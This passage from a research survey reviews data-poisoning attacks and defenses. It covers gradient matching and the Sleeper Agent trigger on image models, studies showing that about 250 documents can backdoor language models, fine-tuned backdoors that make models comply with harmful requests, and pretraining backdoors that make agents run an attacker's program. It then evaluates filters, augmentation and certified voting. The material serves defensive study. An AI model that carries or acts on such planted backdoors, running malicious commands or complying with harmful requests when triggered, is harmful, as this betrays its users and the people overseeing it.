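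The attack's weakness on VGG11 depends partly on which networks are used to make the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues made them on six networks, two of each design, success on VGG11 rose to 35% and the average to 40.67%. To use this approach, the attacker has to guess which designs the victim might use.

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded in 32% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 44% when networks were trained from scratch. They ran only 25 trials for each attack, too few to say which is better, but the result suggests that gradient matching's large advantage over feature-based attacks on CIFAR-10 may not hold for every dataset and network.

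Attacking several targets at once is much harder. With a 4% budget and ε = 16, Geiping and colleagues got the model to assign the attacker's label to a single target 95% of the time. The success rate per target fell to 65% with 4 targets and 18% with 16. The same poisons have to match a separate gradient for each target, and randomly chosen images have little in common. Attacking 16 targets still caused more errors in total, about three on average.

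### Sleeper Agent: any image with a trigger

A backdoor attack avoids the limit on targets because one trigger works on many images. In most backdoor attacks, the trigger is visible in the training data. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching to hide it. The team included Goldstein and others who worked on the Maryland papers.

The trigger is a small colorful patch. To make a network classify patched dogs as cats, the attacker computes the gradient that would train it to do so, then alters ordinary cat pictures until their gradients point the same way. The patch never appears in the training set. In the luggage example, the attacker could put a particular sticker on any bag of a certain type, even though no training image shows the sticker.

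Gradient matching alone succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget, ε = 16 and ResNet-18 victims. Souri and colleagues raised this to 85% with two changes. They altered the images with the largest training gradients, which influence the model most, and they retrained the attacker's network on the poisoned data four times while making the poisons. The retraining addresses the gap in Proposition 1 because it lets the attacker see how a network responds once it has begun to learn from the poisons. Souri and colleagues also measured much higher gradient similarity during the victims' training with both changes than with gradient matching alone, which is further evidence that alignment drives success.

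On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and ε = 16, the trigger worked 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Reducing ε to 8 lowered the ResNet-18 rate to 28%. The poisoned models were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on normal images than the clean models, whereas on CIFAR-10 the difference was negligible.

In black-box tests on CIFAR-10, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time against MobileNetV2 and VGG11. Poisons made on a mix of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 networks succeeded 70% of the time against ResNet-18 and 46% against VGG11. These figures are averages, and Souri and colleagues report that the trigger worked on nearly every image for some pairs of classes but seldom worked for others.

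### Poisoning language models at scale

ImageNet is small compared with the text that developers use to train language models. In the studies below, attackers write the poisoned text directly instead of using gradient matching, and in most cases the text includes both the trigger and the behavior they want. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well gradient matching would work on text, but they are relevant to how an attacker's budget should grow with the size of the training set.

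Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the rest got either half or twice that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

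The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents needed stayed about the same while the training data grew more than twentyfold, whereas needing a fixed percentage would have made larger models harder to poison. Percentage budgets, which already made image attacks hard to compare, can therefore also make an attack on a language model look much harder than it is.

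Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning instruction-following models, reports an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models with only 10 poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000.

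Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages. They planted a different backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Its success rate slowly declined as they continued training the model on clean text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether poisoning survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type during ordinary work. In that case, as in targeted clean-label poisoning, the attacker doesn't have to change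 anything when the model is in use.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, this backdoor survived the clean training. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. By this generous measure, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones were more vulnerable to the same quantity of poison. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of requests for the 4-billion-parameter model.

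The experiment does not directly test the claim of a near-constant number of documents, because 0.1% of the training text is about 100 million tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005% or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the malicious command, though this result comes from a single training run.

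## Defenses tested against these attacks

A defender seldom knows whether the training data has been poisoned, let alone which image the attacker is targeting. Researchers at Maryland and elsewhere have tried removing suspicious images before training, changing how the model trains, and taking a vote among models trained on separate data. Success against an existing attack is weak evidence for a defense, because an attacker who learns of the defense can redesign the poisons to evade it. Tests against such an *adaptive attack* are more informative, but not every defense has been tested against one.

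### Filtering by nearest neighbors

Koh and Liang had suggested that a poison's large movement in feature space might make it detectable. An early Maryland defense, *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), used this idea. It passes every training image through a network, finds the k other images with the most similar features, and drops the image if its label is not the most common one among those neighbors. A feature-collision poison may look like a frog and carry the label "frog", but its features lie among those of airplanes, so the most common label among its neighbors is "airplane" and the filter drops it.

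The filter needs a large enough k because poisons near the same target are also neighbors of one another. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, they cannot form a majority of the k neighbors. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images per class. Much larger values make the filter discard too many ordinary images. The filter also missed more poisons when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others, but duplicating that class's images fixed the problem.

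On CIFAR-10, Peri and colleagues tested 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, all of which had fooled an undefended model. Deep k-NN caught 799 of the 800 poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean images, and every attack then failed. A simpler filter, which drops the images farthest from their class's average features, caught only 395. Against Convex Polytope, Deep k-NN caught all 510 poisons but removed 4.3% of the clean images.

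These tests favored the filter because its features came from a network trained only on clean data. The feature-collision poisons also contained a faint overlay of the target and had no fixed limit on pixel changes. When Han and colleagues limited pixel changes to ε = 8, Deep k-NN detected an average of only 34 of 500 feature-collision poisons, compared with 115 at ε = 22. A likely reason is that tightly limited poisons stay farther from the target.

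Gradient-matching poisons are harder to filter out. They only have to push the model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants, so their features can stay among those of their own class. The team that introduced the attack demonstrated this with 2,000 poisons in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. An outlier filter that discarded 500 images removed 248 poisons and left 1,752. Discarding 500 images at random would have removed about 200.

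Peri and colleagues warned that their defense, Deep k-NN, might work less well against attacks whose poisons do not cluster in feature space. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for gradient matching, which succeeded in 90% of trials against Deep k-NN, about as often as with no defense.

### Noisy gradients and mixed images

The next group of defenses keeps all the images but makes training less sensitive to any small group of them. One method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), was developed in privacy research to stop a model from revealing whether a particular example was in its training data. At each step, DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length and then adds random noise. For example, with a maximum length of 1, it would shorten the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). Enough noise masks the small,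 consistent effect that poisons have on the parameters, but it also masks what the model could have learned from unusual clean images.

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, looked for a cheaper alternative in data augmentation. Besides the usual flips and crops, they tried several stronger methods that other researchers had developed to improve accuracy. *Mixup* replaces training images with weighted averages of two images, and averages their labels in the same way:

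> x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂
>
> ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a poison that changed a pixel by 16 changes it by 8 after mixing, and its label becomes half "frog" and half something else. A successful attack typically leaves the target in a small region that the model misclassifies, surrounded by images of the target's true class. Mixup makes such regions harder to form because it trains the model to make predictions that change gradually between training images.

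*CutMix* pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. *Cutout* blacks out a rectangle instead. *MaxUp* makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one the model currently handles worst. Borgnia and colleagues used MaxUp with four cutout versions of each image.

The researchers tested these defenses with ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned by gradient matching and ε = 16. For the adaptive attack, the attacker made the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. Against DP-SGD, the attacker added similar noise while making the poisons.

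| Defense | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| DP-SGD, noise level 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The paper's results show an accuracy tradeoff, although its title says there is none. Ordinary mixup lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded 72% of the time. MaxUp protected much better but lowered accuracy by 6 points. Mixing four images instead of two lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced the basic attack's success rate to 5%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 55% of the time. By 2021, Borgnia and colleagues were describing the loss as "only a small accuracy trade-off".

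CutMix kept accuracy at 91.6%, and Borgnia and colleagues preferred it to mixup against adaptive attacks because those attacks succeeded 60% of the time instead of 72%. But the basic attack succeeded 75% of the time against CutMix, and an attacker who knows about the defense can still use it, so CutMix has no clear advantage over mixup here. The differences are also uncertain. Borgnia and colleagues say that each figure averages 20 runs, but a success rate over 20 runs must be a multiple of 5%, and 72% is not, so at least some of the figures must come from a different number of runs.

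In the paper's backdoor experiment, the attacker put a visible patch on every training image in one class. The backdoor always worked, and accuracy fell to 85%. CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate to 36% and restored accuracy to 94%, because the model could no longer rely on the patch to recognize that class. Those results came from four runs. When the team repeated the test over 20 runs in 2021, CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%.

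The 2021 work also found that mixup and CutMix each reduced feature collision's success rate from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope's success rate fell less, from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. On ImageNet, mixing two images reduced gradient matching's success rate from 90% to 50%, and mixing four reduced it to 30%, over 10 trials. The attacker did not adapt to the defense in the ImageNet test.

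### Training on poisons

Another approach, which takes more computation, is to make poisons during training and teach the model to resist them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts this approach from *adversarial training*, a standard defense against evasion attacks in which the model trains on images altered to fool it.

Their method randomly splits each training batch into two parts. About three quarters of the images become practice poisons, and the rest become practice targets. The defender picks the most common label among the practice poisons as the wrong label for the targets, then uses five steps of gradient matching to alter the poisons so that they push the model toward that label. The model then trains on both parts with their correct labels. Over many batches, it learns to classify the targets correctly even when nearby training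 images push it toward the wrong answer.

The defender cannot practice on the attacker's real target, but it can make its practice poisons using the exact model being trained, while the real attacker has to use a substitute. This advantage helps explain why five steps are enough for the defender when the original attack uses 250.

Geiping and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. In the results below, the defender trained against the same kind of attack that the real attacker used.

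| Attack | What the victim trains | Success without defense | Success with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All layers from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All layers from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers, briefly | 80% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 100% | 15% |

A defender wouldn't normally know which attack to train against. Training against gradient matching also worked against feature collision, which never succeeded, and Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded in at most 8.3% of trials. Convex Polytope was harder to stop. In a setup close to the original one, training against that attack reduced its success rate only from 90% to 40%.

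Most of these attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker trained the substitute network with the same defense and settings. Geiping and colleagues found this to be the most effective way to get past the defense. Simulating the defense while making the poisons weakened the attack. The MetaPoison attack could not adapt because they used ready-made poisons. Most success rates come from 20 trials, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. Someone may also find a better adaptive attack.

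In the gradient-matching test, the defense lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%, a smaller loss than MaxUp's, and gave better protection. But training took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes, about sixteen times as long. An organization that can barely afford to train an ordinary ImageNet model probably couldn't afford this defense.

Training on poisons is also not always the best defense. When the victim trained only the last layer, two older filters stopped Bullseye Polytope completely and kept accuracy above 91%, while training on poisons left the attack with a 10% success rate and reduced accuracy to 88.6%. One filter, *activation clustering*, splits the training images into two groups by their features to separate poisons from clean images. The other, *spectral signatures*, removes images that lie far out along the direction in which the features vary most. Geiping and colleagues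 gave the second filter the number of poisons to expect, which a real defender would not know. They gave Deep k-NN the same number, but the attack still succeeded in 75% of trials. Some filters can therefore work well in transfer learning, where many poisons gather around the target.

### Voting with a guarantee

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A *certified defense* comes with a proof that a prediction will stay the same as long as no more than a stated number of training examples change. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained such a proof by having many models vote on the answer and leaving each example out of the training data for most of them.

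Their method splits the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. It assigns each image to a part by adding up the image's pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. This depends only on the image, so an attacker who adds or alters one image cannot move the others. To classify a new image, the models vote and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or removing one training image affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

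Suppose 200 models vote on the attacker's bag, with 140 votes for "dangerous" and 60 for "safe". At worst, each change to the training set moves one vote from "dangerous" to "safe", which narrows the gap by two. After 40 changes the vote could be tied at 100 each. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give any tie to the class with the lower number. If that is "dangerous", the prediction survives 40 changes. If it is "safe", the guarantee covers only 39, after which "dangerous" still leads by at least 101 to 99. In general, the guaranteed number of changes is

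> r = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

where n₁ is the winner's votes and n₂ the runner-up's, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the guarantee is the smallest value of r over all the winner's rivals.

Each image altered by a clean-label attack counts twice against this allowance, as one removal and one addition. Changing an image's pixels changes their sum, which may move the image to a different part. One model then loses the original and another gains the poison, so two votes can change. A guarantee against 40 additions or removals therefore covers 20 altered images, and a guarantee against 39 covers 19.

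With 50 models, the defense correctly classified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images and certified those predictions against the insertion or deletion of nine training images. That covers four altered images, far fewer than the 500 that gradient matching typically uses on this dataset. The guarantee is a lower limit, so the defense may stop larger attacks, but the proof does not cover them.

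The method greatly reduced accuracy. Each model saw only about 1,000 training images and was right 56.4% of the time on average, while their combined vote was right 70.2% of the time. The guarantee can never cover more changes than half the number of models, so adding models could in principle allow a larger guarantee. But with 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and half of the images had a guarantee against only five changes. The method did better on simpler images. On a set of German traffic signs, it was right 89.2% of the time and certified half of the test images against 20 changes.

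Levine and Feizi obtained much larger guarantees against attackers who can change only labels. Because the images are unaltered, every model can safely learn from all of them, while using only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, half of the CIFAR-10 test images had a guarantee against 392 changed labels, at 89.0% accuracy. This variant offers no guarantee against clean-label poisoning.

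### Filtering during training and from known poisons

Later filters were designed to find gradient-matching poisons without relying on neighbors' labels. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) first tested different subsets of 500 poisons to see how many an attack needs. They found that only 8% were responsible for gradient matching's success in training from scratch, compared with about 90% for Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning.

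Yang and colleagues argue that small pixel changes can bring only some images' gradients close to the one the attacker wants. These gradients move away from the rest of their class, and early in training they become isolated even from one another. Their defense, EPIC, repeatedly picks representative images from each class, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no other images assigned to it. EPIC needs no clean network or verified data, and Yang and colleagues report that it is 6.9 times as fast as training on poisons.

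EPIC can discard a lot of clean data. In every gradient-matching test that Han and colleagues published in October 2026, it removed more than 19,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At ε = 8, it caught an average of only 58 of the 500 poisons, whereas removing the same number of training images at random would have caught about 194. Gradient matching still succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials, possibly because EPIC removed the few poisons the attack depended on, but Han and colleagues did not check which ones those were.

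Their own defense, SAGE, starts from a small set of examples that somebody has already inspected. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons from the class the attacker altered. SAGE uses a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to measure how similar each remaining training image is to these 22 examples. For each image, it gives the most similar examples the most weight, and it removes the image if the two poisons have at least half of the total weight.

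SAGE kept the success rate of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching to at most 5% at all three pixel limits tested. In every case it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. Against gradient matching it discarded fewer than 900 images, less than a twentieth as many as EPIC, though up to half of the images it removed across all the tests were clean. It was less effective against backdoors, one of which still worked 46% of the time, down from 94%.

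The gradient-matching success rates are hard to interpret because every defense in the comparison appeared to work. Deep k-NN limited the attack's success rate to between 5% and 10%, whereas Borgnia and colleagues had measured 90%. At ε = 8, Deep k-NN removed only about 205 images (0.4% of the training data), 19 of them poisons, yet accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by five points, so the defended and undefended models may have differed in some other way that also weakened the attack. The number of poisons SAGE detected is therefore better evidence of its effectiveness than the attack's success rate.

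SAGE also assumes that the defender has already found two poisons, which may be the hardest part. If 1% of the images are poisons, a perfect inspector would have to examine about 200 randomly chosen images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, an inspector would need to examine about 1,400 images and would probably mark some poisons as clean. Han and colleagues did not test how SAGE performs when the verified set contains such mistakes.

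The SAGE researchers also did not test any adaptive attacks. They argue that such attacks would be difficult without access to SAGE's network or knowledge of which examples the defender has verified. But they acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two known examples would no longer help to find the rest. An attacker could do this without either the access or the knowledge. Filters can also fail on text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a way of poisoning language models that survived all 11 data-level defenses tested.
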